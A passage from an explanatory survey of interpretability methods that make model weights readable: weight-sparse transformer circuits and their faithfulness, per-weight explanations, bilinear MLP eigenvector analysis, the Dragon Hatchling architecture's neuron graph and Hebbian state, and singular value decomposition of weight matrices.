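Even a sparse model can have millions of connections, so Gao and colleagues looked for the parts that carry out 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string.

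The nodes of a circuit are neurons, single channels of an attention head's queries, keys or values, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A search program gives every node an adjustable number and keeps the node if that number is positive. Otherwise, it fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text. The program adjusts these numbers to minimise

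task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. Keeping or dropping a node is all or nothing, which gives no gradient to follow, so the program borrows the gradient of a smooth curve. It then chooses the circuit size at which the task loss reaches a target, usually 0.15. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

The researchers ran the same search on a dense model that predicts Python about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

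OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off. If the total number of weights grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, circuits get smaller and predictions improve. Longer training also improved predictions, but it generally made circuits larger.

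### How the model closes a quotation mark

The text `print("hello` should continue with `")`, and `print('hello` with `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

It starts with two neurons in the first MLP layer. Neuron 863 detects double quotes and neuron 2790 detects single quotes. Within the circuit, each reads one residual channel and writes to two. If we call the neurons' activations d and s and simplify all the weights to 1 or −1, the two channels they write to are

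channel 985 = d + s

channel 460 = d − s

Channel 985 is positive on an opening quote, single or double, so it marks where the string began. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records which kind was used.

An attention head in a later layer uses channel 985 for its keys and channel 460 for its values. Its query is a positive constant. As an invented example, suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0. The head then gives the opening quote e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of its attention. Its output is about 0.94 if the opening quote is double and −0.94 if it is single. The head writes this output to channel 83, and the sign determines which closing quote becomes more likely.

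The head needs both channels. If it also used the type for its keys, a single quote would get a score of −5 and almost no attention, so the head couldn't copy the quote's type.

The circuit's nine edges are two into the neurons, four out of them, and three through the attention head. But the two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges, so 32 of them play no part in this task. Some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across all the training text and others don't. Even so, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following edges, without any examples of the task.

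### Predicting the model's mistakes

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, which gives a measure of nesting depth. A later head activates only if this average is high enough, and then makes `]]` more likely.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the model answers `]]` when the average is above 0.07 and `]` when it is below. A flat list with one open bracket in 20 tokens gives 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if a comment before the flat list contains a stray bracket, there may be two open brackets in 25 tokens. The average is then 0.08, and the model will probably answer `]]`, which is wrong. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05,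 and the model will probably answer `]`, which is also wrong.

The real model made both mistakes, and Gao and colleagues confirmed the mistake on long lists without pruning the model. They had used their account to predict these errors on inputs outside the task, and the correct predictions are better evidence for it than a small circuit alone.

This circuit would be harder to find by following edges, because its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers also left out components that seemed redundant, which have another 1,217 edges.

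A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that position and copy the type. This resembles an induction head, which also depends on an earlier head moving a label to the right position. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers chose them because they looked simple.

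### Are the circuits faithful?

When Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average (mean ablation), the model still did the task, so the circuit is sufficient. When they instead fixed only the circuit's nodes, performance collapsed, so the circuit is also necessary. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search selects for circuits that pass that test. The researchers don't consider mean ablation a perfect measure of whether a circuit matches the model's real computation.

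*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, but on the third only some sparse models did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but further tests showed that a small, readable circuit can still misrepresent how the model works.

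The first of these tests used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods" and "when" after the same words with "rita" instead of "leo". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Since the search can find a circuit for a task the model never learned, the circuit it finds for a real task may not work the way the model does.

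Drori then compared the nodes' behaviour before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends mainly to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it attends equally to every token and still works, because the search kept only value channels that are nearly inactive except on names. Another node separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

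The clearest failure was on new inputs. In "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun matches the first person's gender. The search used only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender gives the same answer. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Yet in 77 successful runs of the search, many circuits followed that rule and were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender.

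One cause may be the rescaling in layer normalisation. Suppose the full model's final stream has size 10 and contains 1 unit in the direction of the right answer, which becomes 0.1 after rescaling. A pruned circuit might keep only 0.3 units but shrink the whole stream to size 0.5, which gives 0.6. The circuit then gives the right answer more confidently with less evidence. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation isn't the whole problem.

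A reply to Drori's post points to another cause. Suppose two nodes contribute 5 and −5 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, so the search can discard them, although removing either alone would change the output by 5. The reply suggests letting an adversary restore whichever set of discarded nodes raises the loss most, so that a circuit can't pass the test by depending on such a cancellation.

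Drori set discarded nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. Another commenter reported that averages usually gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Drori treats the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse models. The weights in a sparse model are the ones it actually uses, even if pruning selects the wrong subset of them.

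### Weightpedia

Researchers can also study a sparse model's weights without choosing a task. The website Weightpedia is a reference to the individual weights of OpenAI's sparse Python model. Its two creators aim to write a short program that predicts when a given weight matters, according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI to make a viewer for the same model's neurons, and labels the viewer as not yet fully validated.

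The creators explain their method in a paper. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and proposes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which picks out the places where the weight should matter. The researchers then test each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters:

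recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight kept only there) ÷ (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

"Inverse" is calculated in the same way as recovery, but with the weight kept only where, according to the function, it doesn't matter. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only in the chosen places cuts the rise to 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only in the other places leaves a rise of 0.00038, inverse is 0.05. The score is then 0.9, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.95. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function selects no more than half of all positions.

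| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures count only nonzero weights in MLP layers. By the stricter test, about six in seven of the sparse model's weights have no reliable description. Many weights have too small an effect to measure well, and among those with a large effect, about a quarter pass. The true share of weights that can be described may also be higher, because the functions use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas like "this refers to a person".

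The scores for neuron 863, the double-quote detector, show that a task can be much narrower than a weight's full role. One of the neuron's four incoming weights belongs to the quote-closing circuit. Over ordinary Python code, that weight matters mainly inside strings that follow an equals sign, with a score of 0.99. Two others matter around dictionary entries and documentation strings, although the effect of at least one is barely measurable. The fourth scores 0. For neuron 2790, the weight in the circuit matters at tokens that contain a single quote and scores 0.98. Another weight seems to matter for quoted items in lists, but it scores only 0.34.

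Individual weights can also show how a neuron reaches its activation. A neuron in Drori's sparse model activates on verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its incoming weights raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed". Someone looking only at the neuron's activations couldn't tell whether verbs of thought lower its activation or have no effect on it.

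A passing score shows when a weight matters, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't claim to know what it computes there.

### Cost, and links to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Special hardware would help, but it would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models of this kind to catch up with dense ones, and they suggest aiming for sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, from 2020.

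The largest models in their comparison have 14.8 million nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in formal proofs. With 90% of its weights at zero, such a model still has roughly 42 million nonzero weights, but that is one in ten rather than one in 1,000. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), it remains hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

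Using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one could avoid some of the extra compute that sparse models need. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its residual stream and the dense model's before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalizes translation errors in both directions. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of a combined run, in which one model runs up to a bridge and the other continues from the translated activations.

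The researchers tested this with two four-layer models. They gave the models a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single quote. When they translated this change and applied it to the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test on a channel that marks whether a line should end in a colon also raised the dense model's probability of a colon, though less steeply.

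These results suggest that the models represent some of the same information in ways the bridges can translate, but they don't show that the models compute it in the same way. Bridges match activations, and networks with the same activations on all the available data can have different weights, as the XOR network and its altered copy do.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains an existing model, such as GPT-2, to make its attention sparse. For two well-known tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original model's more than expected by chance, but the overlap was limited. The further training reorganised the computation, so the sparse model isn't a reliable guide to how the original works.

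### Replacing the nonlinearity

Bilinear MLPs leave the weights dense and change what each neuron does with them. Like a neuron in a Qwen model, a bilinear neuron has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies the two totals, but it doesn't apply a nonlinear function to either total first:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If neuron k has incoming weights w_k and v_k, its activation is (w_k · x)(v_k · x).

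Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that this would make layers easier to interpret. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the idea into a method. They first choose an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5. Let c_k be the effect of neuron k's outgoing weights in that direction. The layer's output in the direction is then

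y = Σ_k c_k (w_k · x)(v_k · x) = xᵀ Q x, where Q = Σ_k c_k w_k v_kᵀ

In the interaction matrix Q, the entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. Because x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, replacing each pair of mirrored entries with their average makes Q symmetric without changing the output.

A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. An eigenvector v_i is a direction that the matrix only stretches, by a factor λ_i called its eigenvalue. If the eigenvectors have length 1, then

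y = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

The output is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one direction in the input. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the output.

XOR is a good example in two dimensions. Take three bilinear neurons that compute x₁·x₁, x₂·x₂ and x₁·x₂, with outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −2. The interaction matrix, before and after averaging the mirrored entries, is

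Q = [1, −2; 0, 1] → [1, −1; −1, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The direction (1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 2, and (1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 0. At length 1, the first eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, so

y = 2 · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = (x₁ − x₂)²

The output is 1 when the two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. Three neurons reduce to one direction, the difference between the inputs. The interaction matrix also avoids the problem with boundary detectors in InceptionV1, where opposite effects cancelled in the expanded weights, because it has separate entries for each input's own effect and for the interaction between the two.

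Squaring removes the sign, so an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. An input that matches part of the pattern and part of its negative gets a weaker response.

### Reading a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They could project each eigenvector back onto the pixels and look at it as a picture, without running the network on any images.

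Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were large. The two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5 in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors count against a 5, for example by detecting an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a few eigenvectors for each digit barely reduced accuracy. The strongest eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

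Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task from a public interpretability challenge whose solution was already known. The challenge's classifier had learned to output "true" when an image resembled a specific picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset, a hint and several methods. The new method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so the researchers trained a bilinear network on the same task. This network had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was a picture of the hidden target. The task suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for an image and its negative.

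The pictures also show overfitting, which is when a network learns chance details of its training data. Without safeguards against overfitting, some eigenvectors were concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

The researchers used the eigenvectors to design adversarial examples, again without running the network. Adding an eigenvector for 3 to an image could also excite eigenvectors for other digits, because the digits' eigenvectors overlap. So they calculated a mask that excites one eigenvector and none of the other leading ones. In two dimensions, if the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the second.

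The mask for 3 doesn't look like a 3, but it made the network mistake other digits for a 3 much more often than scrambled versions of the mask did. For an overfitted network, a mask worked even when it covered only edge pixels that are almost always blank in real images. This confirms that the strange pixels in the eigenvectors affect what the network does.

### Bilinear language models

The digit classifier's inputs are pixels, which people can look at, and its outputs are digits, which already have names. A layer deep inside a language model has neither advantage, so Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the layer's inputs and outputs, then used the weights to calculate how pairs of input features produce each output feature.

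The main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates on words such as "not" when other features are promoting negative words such as "bad", and it promotes positive words instead. The interaction matrix has large weights between the features for "not" and the features for negative sentiment, but almost none between a feature and itself, so the output feature activates only when both kinds are present.

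This is AND, and it has a recognisable pattern of eigenvalues. For y = x₁x₂, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5:

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

The two terms are equal and cancel when one input is on, but when both are on, the second term is zero and the output is 1. The output feature in the language model likewise has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation. The researchers say they picked this example because it was clear.

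They then looked at many output features in this model and in two others with 12 and 16 layers, at a layer about two thirds of the way through each. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature is active. The estimates were generally worse when it was inactive, so a few eigenvectors are better at predicting how strongly a feature activates than whether it does.

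Eigenvectors can also mix meanings, because they have to be at right angles even when the meaningful directions aren't. Suppose an output is the sum of the squares of the input's components along a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4, so neither matches a or b. Pearce and colleagues suggest looking instead for sparse combinations of directions in the weights, which wouldn't need to be at right angles.

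### What each design gives up

| | Weight-sparse transformers | Bilinear MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for similar ability | Slightly higher loss with the same data, equal loss with the same training time |
| What becomes readable | Single connections throughout the model | Interactions between inputs within one MLP layer |
| What still needs data | Labelling nodes and finding the circuit for a task | Finding input and output features in deep models |
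| Largest demonstration | Interpreted circuits for three simple Python tasks, one of them in a model with more than ten layers | A sentiment circuit in a six-layer model, and estimates of feature activations in a 16-layer one |

Bilinear layers are practical enough that a developer could consider them for an ordinary language model, but they solve a smaller part of the problem than sparse training does. They leave attention and normalisation unchanged. Two bilinear layers in a row also produce products of four inputs, which the eigenvectors of one layer don't describe. Sparse training covers attention as well, and its nodes are part of the model itself. In a deep bilinear model, the nodes come from an SAE, so they can change between training runs and be affected by absorption.

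## What does the Dragon Hatchling architecture make readable?

Pearce and colleagues had to train SAEs to find nodes in a deep bilinear model. In the Dragon Hatchling architecture, or BDH, the neurons themselves are meant to be the nodes. *The Dragon Hatchling*, by Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues at the AI company Pathway (2025), presents BDH as a language model made of neurons that exchange signals over a graph. It also proposes BDH as a model of how a brain could handle language.

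BDH has two kinds of connection between neurons. Training sets the first kind, which then stays fixed like the weights of any other network. The second kind starts at zero and changes as the model processes a text. The "synapses" that Kosowski and colleagues report as tracking a single concept are connections of the second kind, so those results don't come from reading trained weights.

### One update with three neurons

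Each neuron has two activations, x and y, and neither can be negative. Leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

x = x_prev + ReLU(G_x y_prev)

y = ReLU(G_y σ x) ⊙ x

where "prev" marks values from the layer before. The matrices G_x and G_y contain trained weights. The matrix σ is the state, with one entry for every pair of neurons. After each token, the model updates it:

new σ = decay · (σ + y_prev xᵀ)

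This is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the link between two neurons when activity in one is followed by activity in the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has three neurons, A, B and C, and its state is still empty. On one word, A has an x and a y of 1 in the previous layer, and B and C are inactive. G_x has a weight of 2 from A to B, so in the next layer A keeps its x of 1 and B gets an x of 2. The rule multiplies each neuron's earlier y by every neuron's new x. The entry for A and B therefore grows by 1 × 2 = 2, the entry for A and itself grows by 1 × 1 = 1, and the rest stay at zero.

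A few words later, B and C each have an x of 1 and A has an x of 0. The entry for A and B now produces a signal of 2 × 1 = 2 at A. If G_y has a weight of 1 from A to C, C gets a total of 2, and its y is 2 × 1 = 2. Without the earlier word, σ would still be zero, and so would C's y, even though the trained weights are the same.

This example ignores decay. If the state kept 90% of its strength from one word to the next, the entry of 2 would shrink to about 0.7 after ten words.

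Kosowski and colleagues interpret an entry of σ as a measure of how strongly the text so far suggests that one neuron implies another. The direction of the implication isn't entirely clear. In their list of rules, A's later activity would excite B, but in the equations for the model they trained, which the example follows, B's later activity reactivates A.

Adding up the contributions of all earlier tokens, again without decay, gives

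σx = Σ y_then (x_then · x_now)

This is a form of attention without the softmax. The model compares its current x with the x of every earlier token and retrieves the y values that were paired with similar ones. In the example, x was (1, 2, 0) on the first word and (0, 1, 1) on the later one. Their dot product is 2, so the state returns twice the earlier y, which was (1, 0, 0).

Each entry of σ is a running total of products of two neurons' activations, so σ doesn't exist until the model processes some text. Reading σ is therefore closer to reading the model's memory of that text than to reading its weights. Someone who has only the model file can calculate G_x and G_y, but not σ.

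### Weights between neurons

Kosowski and colleagues didn't train G_x and G_y entry by entry. All their experiments use BDH-GPU, a version designed for graphics processors, which has three smaller matrices. E compresses the activations of n neurons into d numbers, and D_x and D_y expand those numbers back to n:

G_x = D_x E

G_y = D_y E

Each neuron-to-neuron weight is thus a virtual weight that runs through a shared vector of d numbers.

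In a model with 32,768 neurons and a shared vector of 256 numbers, G_x has about 1.07 billion entries, while D_x and E together have about 16.8 million, so some interference is unavoidable. Kosowski and colleagues expect noise from this compression to dominate most entries of G_x. They look for real connections among the largest positive entries, which they think stand out from the noise.

Two design choices should still make this graph easier to read than a transformer's. Every layer uses the same three matrices, so the whole model has one graph instead of separate weights for each layer. Activations are also never negative, so a positive weight always excites the next neuron and a negative weight always inhibits it, apart from the effects of normalisation.

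### Recovering the state

BDH-GPU doesn't store σ either. It compresses each y with E before adding it to the state, which leaves a smaller matrix:

ρ = Eσ

In the model above, this means storing 256 numbers for each neuron instead of 32,768.

Nobody can get σ back from ρ alone, because many different states compress to the same numbers. To recover σ, Kosowski and colleagues return to the activations and add up the products that the Hebbian rule would have stored:

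σ = Σ y_then x_thenᵀ U^(t − then)

Here t is the current position in the text, and U rotates or weakens older contributions.

The recovered σ isn't exactly what the model remembers. BDH-GPU normalises each compressed vector before storing it, so the relation between ρ and σ is only approximate. The recovered matrix also contains distinctions that the model has lost. Suppose E compresses three neurons into two numbers:

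E = [1, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1]

The result is (1, 1) both when A and B each have a y of 1 and when only C does. The recovered σ has different entries in the two cases, but the model's memory is identical. With 256 numbers and few active neurons, such overlaps should usually be partial, but compression can't avoid all of them.

### The shape of the graph

The main evidence about trained weights concerns the overall structure of G_x. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model with 24 million parameters, eight layers and four heads, which in BDH are groups of neurons. They repeated the training with five random seeds. For each model, they split G_x into 16 blocks by the heads where each connection starts and ends. Each block has 8,192 neurons on each side, which gives about 67 million possible connections.

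In all five models, 12 of the 16 blocks had the distribution Kosowski and colleagues expected, with a roughly symmetrical bulk of noise and a long tail of large positive weights. The other four lacked this tail. The researchers think those four carry inhibitory signals, but leave them out of the discussion because they have no convincing way to separate negative signals from noise.

The paper then examines one representative block in detail. The positive tail separates from the noise at a weight of about 1.2. Keeping only weights at least that large leaves 46,820 connections, fewer than one in a thousand, or about six per neuron. The distribution of connections per neuron is heavy-tailed, meaning that many neurons have few connections and a few have very many, as in many natural networks.

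The connections also form groups. Newman modularity, a standard measure of this, is the share of connections that fall within groups minus the share expected by chance. Suppose a graph has 100 connections and two groups of equal size. By chance, about half the connections would fall within a group. If 90 do, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

In the block that Kosowski and colleagues examined, modularity was highest when they kept only weights above about 1.0, and it stayed high with more than a million connections. In random graphs and in products of random low-rank matrices, it quickly fell towards zero as they added connections. The low-rank comparison shows that multiplying two small matrices doesn't produce this structure by itself.

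Kosowski and colleagues propose that groups help separate a signal from the noise in G_x. Suppose five neurons in a group are active, and each has a weight of 1 to a sixth member. The sixth neuron receives a total of 5 plus some noise, while a neuron outside the group receives only noise. A threshold halfway between 0 and 5 lets the sixth neuron activate and keeps the outside neuron off, even if no single weight is reliable. They show mathematically that such a mechanism can work, and they consider it plausible that training produces groups for this reason.

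These results don't include a comparison between BDH and a trained transformer, so they don't show that the architecture is responsible. Neurons in an ordinary transformer also have virtual weights between them, and the same analysis could show whether those weights form groups too.

The cut-off of 1.2 also needs a functional test, such as deleting the weights below it and measuring the loss. The shape of a distribution can suggest where noise ends, but this test would be more direct. In the small transformer that Turner and colleagues expanded, some large virtual weights had almost no effect and many smaller ones were useful. Kosowski and colleagues describe how the neurons are grouped but don't identify what any group does, so their analysis is still far from reading a circuit such as InceptionV1's curve detectors.

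### Sparse activations

Kosowski and colleagues say that about 5% of BDH-GPU's neurons are active at a time, although they give this figure for y in one place and for x in another. They attribute this sparsity largely to the ReLUs and the large number of neurons. Training included no penalty on activations of the kind SAEs use.

One experiment tested whether activity depends on how predictable the text is. A four-layer model with 65,536 neurons was trained to predict a sequence of letters arranged in cycles. Each cycle began with the same 13 letters, followed by a random eight-letter word repeated eight times. In the second layer, between 4% and 7.5% of neurons had a nonzero y while the model was memorising a new word. The share fell to about 2.5% during the repetitions, when the next letter was predictable.

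In this model, 2.5% of a single layer is about 1,600 neurons and 7.5% is about 4,900, so following a prediction neuron by neuron would still require some way to find the important ones. A neuron that is seldom active can also be polysemantic.

### Two synapses

Kosowski and colleagues describe BDH's representations as monosemantic, but their main examples are entries of σ rather than neurons. They trained an eight-layer model to translate the proceedings of the European Parliament and recovered σ for one head in layer 5. They then searched for entries that distinguish sentences containing a concept from those without it.

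"The Dragon Hatchling" presents two such entries, named the currency synapse and the country synapse. Each changes abruptly after words related to its concept. The currency synapse responds to "British Pound" in English and to "livre sterling" in French, so it isn't tied to one spelling. The examples also include translations from Spanish and Portuguese.

The researchers report a statistical test for the currency synapse only. They had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. A one-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the rankings of two groups, gave U = 2,368 out of a possible 2,500, with p < 10⁻¹⁴. Dividing U by its maximum gives the AUROC, about 0.95. (The researchers also give a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, but the value of U implies 0.89.)

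Testing on new sentences matters because the search covered so many candidates. Even 8,192 neurons have 67 million possible pairs, so some would separate a small set of sentences by chance. A chance match would be very unlikely to score 0.95 on new sentences. The country synapse has no comparable test.

A high score doesn't show exactly what the synapse tracks. Sentences about currencies probably also mention prices, banks and trade more often than other political sentences do, so the synapse might track money or economics in general. Testing it on sentences about budgets or banks that don't name a currency would help settle this. Sentence length could also affect the score, because σ adds up over a text and a longer sentence has more chances to strengthen an entry.

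The neurons linked by the currency synapse may each have several meanings even if the synapse has only one. Suppose neuron A responds to currencies and sports, and neuron B responds to currencies and weather. The product of their activations is large only when both are active, which is mostly when the text mentions a currency. The pair would then seem to detect only currencies, although each neuron also responds to another topic. Testing each neuron separately on the same 100 sentences would be a simple way to check for this.

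The test is also purely correlational. It selects the entry of σ that best separates two kinds of sentence, much as the single-neuron probes of Gurnee and colleagues select neurons, and like those probes, it doesn't show that the model uses the information to translate. One could test this by subtracting the entry's approximate contribution from the compressed state and checking whether the model gets currencies wrong more often than after a similar change to another entry. Kosowski and colleagues report no such ablation for either synapse. They also don't compare the synapses with an ordinary probe or an SAE on the same model, so it isn't clear that these concepts are easier to find in σ than in activations.

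### Joining two models

A more direct experiment on the weights involved joining two models together. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model with 24,576 neurons to translate between English and Spanish and made two copies. They trained one further on English and French and the other on English and Portuguese. They then put the neurons of both copies into a single model, averaged the few parameters that don't belong to particular neurons, and tested it without any more training. Lower losses are better:

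| Model | French to English | Portuguese to English | English to French | English to Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French copy | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 2.54 |
| Portuguese copy | 0.76 | 0.34 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Joined model | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The joined model translates into English almost as well as the better copy for each language. A model that writes English while ignoring the source text has a loss of about 0.65. When the joined model translates from English, it mixes Spanish, French and Portuguese within a sentence. Kosowski and colleagues found that a small amount of further training fixes this.

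"The Dragon Hatchling" presents the joined model as evidence that researchers can combine BDH models like computer programs, because the models keep concepts separate. A simpler explanation is that both halves write to the same shared vector, so each layer pools the signals of two closely related models. Pooling could work well even if individual neurons had no clear roles. Joining the models also creates untrained weights between the French neurons and the Portuguese ones. Those weights may work reasonably well because both copies started from the same model and still use the shared vector in similar ways. Joining two models with different random starts would be a harder test.

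### Performance and follow-up work

A readable architecture is more useful if it performs as well as an ordinary one. Kosowski and colleagues, who developed BDH, say that it rivals GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, when both are trained on the same data. Their published graph covers a translation task, and the version that matches the transformer at every size tested has extra gating that plain BDH-GPU lacks. The structural analysis of G_x comes from a model near the bottom of the size range.

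Models with the same number of parameters can also use different amounts of computation. Because BDH's layers share their weights, an eight-layer model uses most of its parameters eight times for each token, while a standard transformer uses most of its parameters once. BDH could avoid some of this computation by skipping inactive neurons, but the researchers' basic estimate doesn't assume that it does.

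Pathway's follow-up work has focused on performance. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 150 million parameters that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The system stores information from the examples in a changing memory while its trained weights stay fixed. It solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles with up to two attempts each, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. The paper also mentions early experiments in which models with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters improved with size much as transformers do.

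The evidence about what the memory can hold comes from changing the puzzles, not from reading the state. The system learned up to eight colour substitutions at once and applied them correctly in all 96 tests. Sorting bars by height was harder. After examples with two to four bars, the system sorted eight bars correctly in only 1 of 24 tests. In a separate set of 24 tests, adding an example with eight bars raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 13. The original examples therefore seem to have given too little information about longer sequences, but the system also has trouble carrying out the sorting. Reading the state might show directly whether the system had the right rule in memory when it failed.

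Outside researchers can't easily try this, because the system's dimensions and exact update rules are proprietary. Co-authors from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the ARC-AGI-1 score, but had no access to the weights.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the original interpretability results yet. Replicating them should be feasible, since Pathway has released code for BDH-GPU, and Kosowski and colleagues say it is enough to reproduce their experiments on a single GPU node. Researchers could then use the same trained model to compare the currency synapse with a linear probe, an SAE and the synapse's own two neurons.

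## Can an ordinary network's weights be split into readable parts?

Weight-sparse transformers, bilinear MLPs and BDH require training a new model. For an existing network, researchers can keep the trained weights unchanged and look for a better way to divide them up. A mechanism may be spread across many neurons, and one neuron may serve many mechanisms, so dividing the weights by neuron, attention head or matrix may not separate the mechanisms. There are infinitely many ways to write a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, and the difficulty is choosing one whose parts match what the network does.

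### Singular value decomposition

The standard choice is singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs nothing but the matrix. If a matrix W turns an input x into Wx, then

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix that takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and writes the result along a direction u. The read directions v are all at right angles, as are the write directions u. The terms run from the largest σ to the smallest.

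The matrix [3, 0; 4, 5], for example, has singular values of about 6.71 and 2.24, and its two terms are

[3, 0; 4, 5] = [1.5, 1.5; 4.5, 4.5] + [1.5, −1.5; −0.5, 0.5]

The first term reads the sum of the two inputs, and the second reads their difference.

Now suppose that the first input means "cat", the second means "dog", and the two are never on together. The natural description is that "cat" writes (3, 4) and "dog" writes (0, 5), which corresponds to a different sum:

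[3, 0; 4, 5] = [3, 0; 4, 0] + [0, 0; 0, 5]

Here each input uses one part. With the SVD, "cat" needs both terms, (1.5, 4.5) + (1.5, −0.5), and so does "dog". Someone who kept only the larger term would get (1.5, 4.5) for both animals and couldn't tell them apart.

The SVD misses the natural split because (3, 4) and (0, 5) aren't at right angles. It can't produce more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can't give each feature its own term when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It also ignores the nonlinearities that come after the matrix. However, it gives the same answer every time, apart from flipped signs and ties between equal singular values.

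### Naming singular vectors in CLIP

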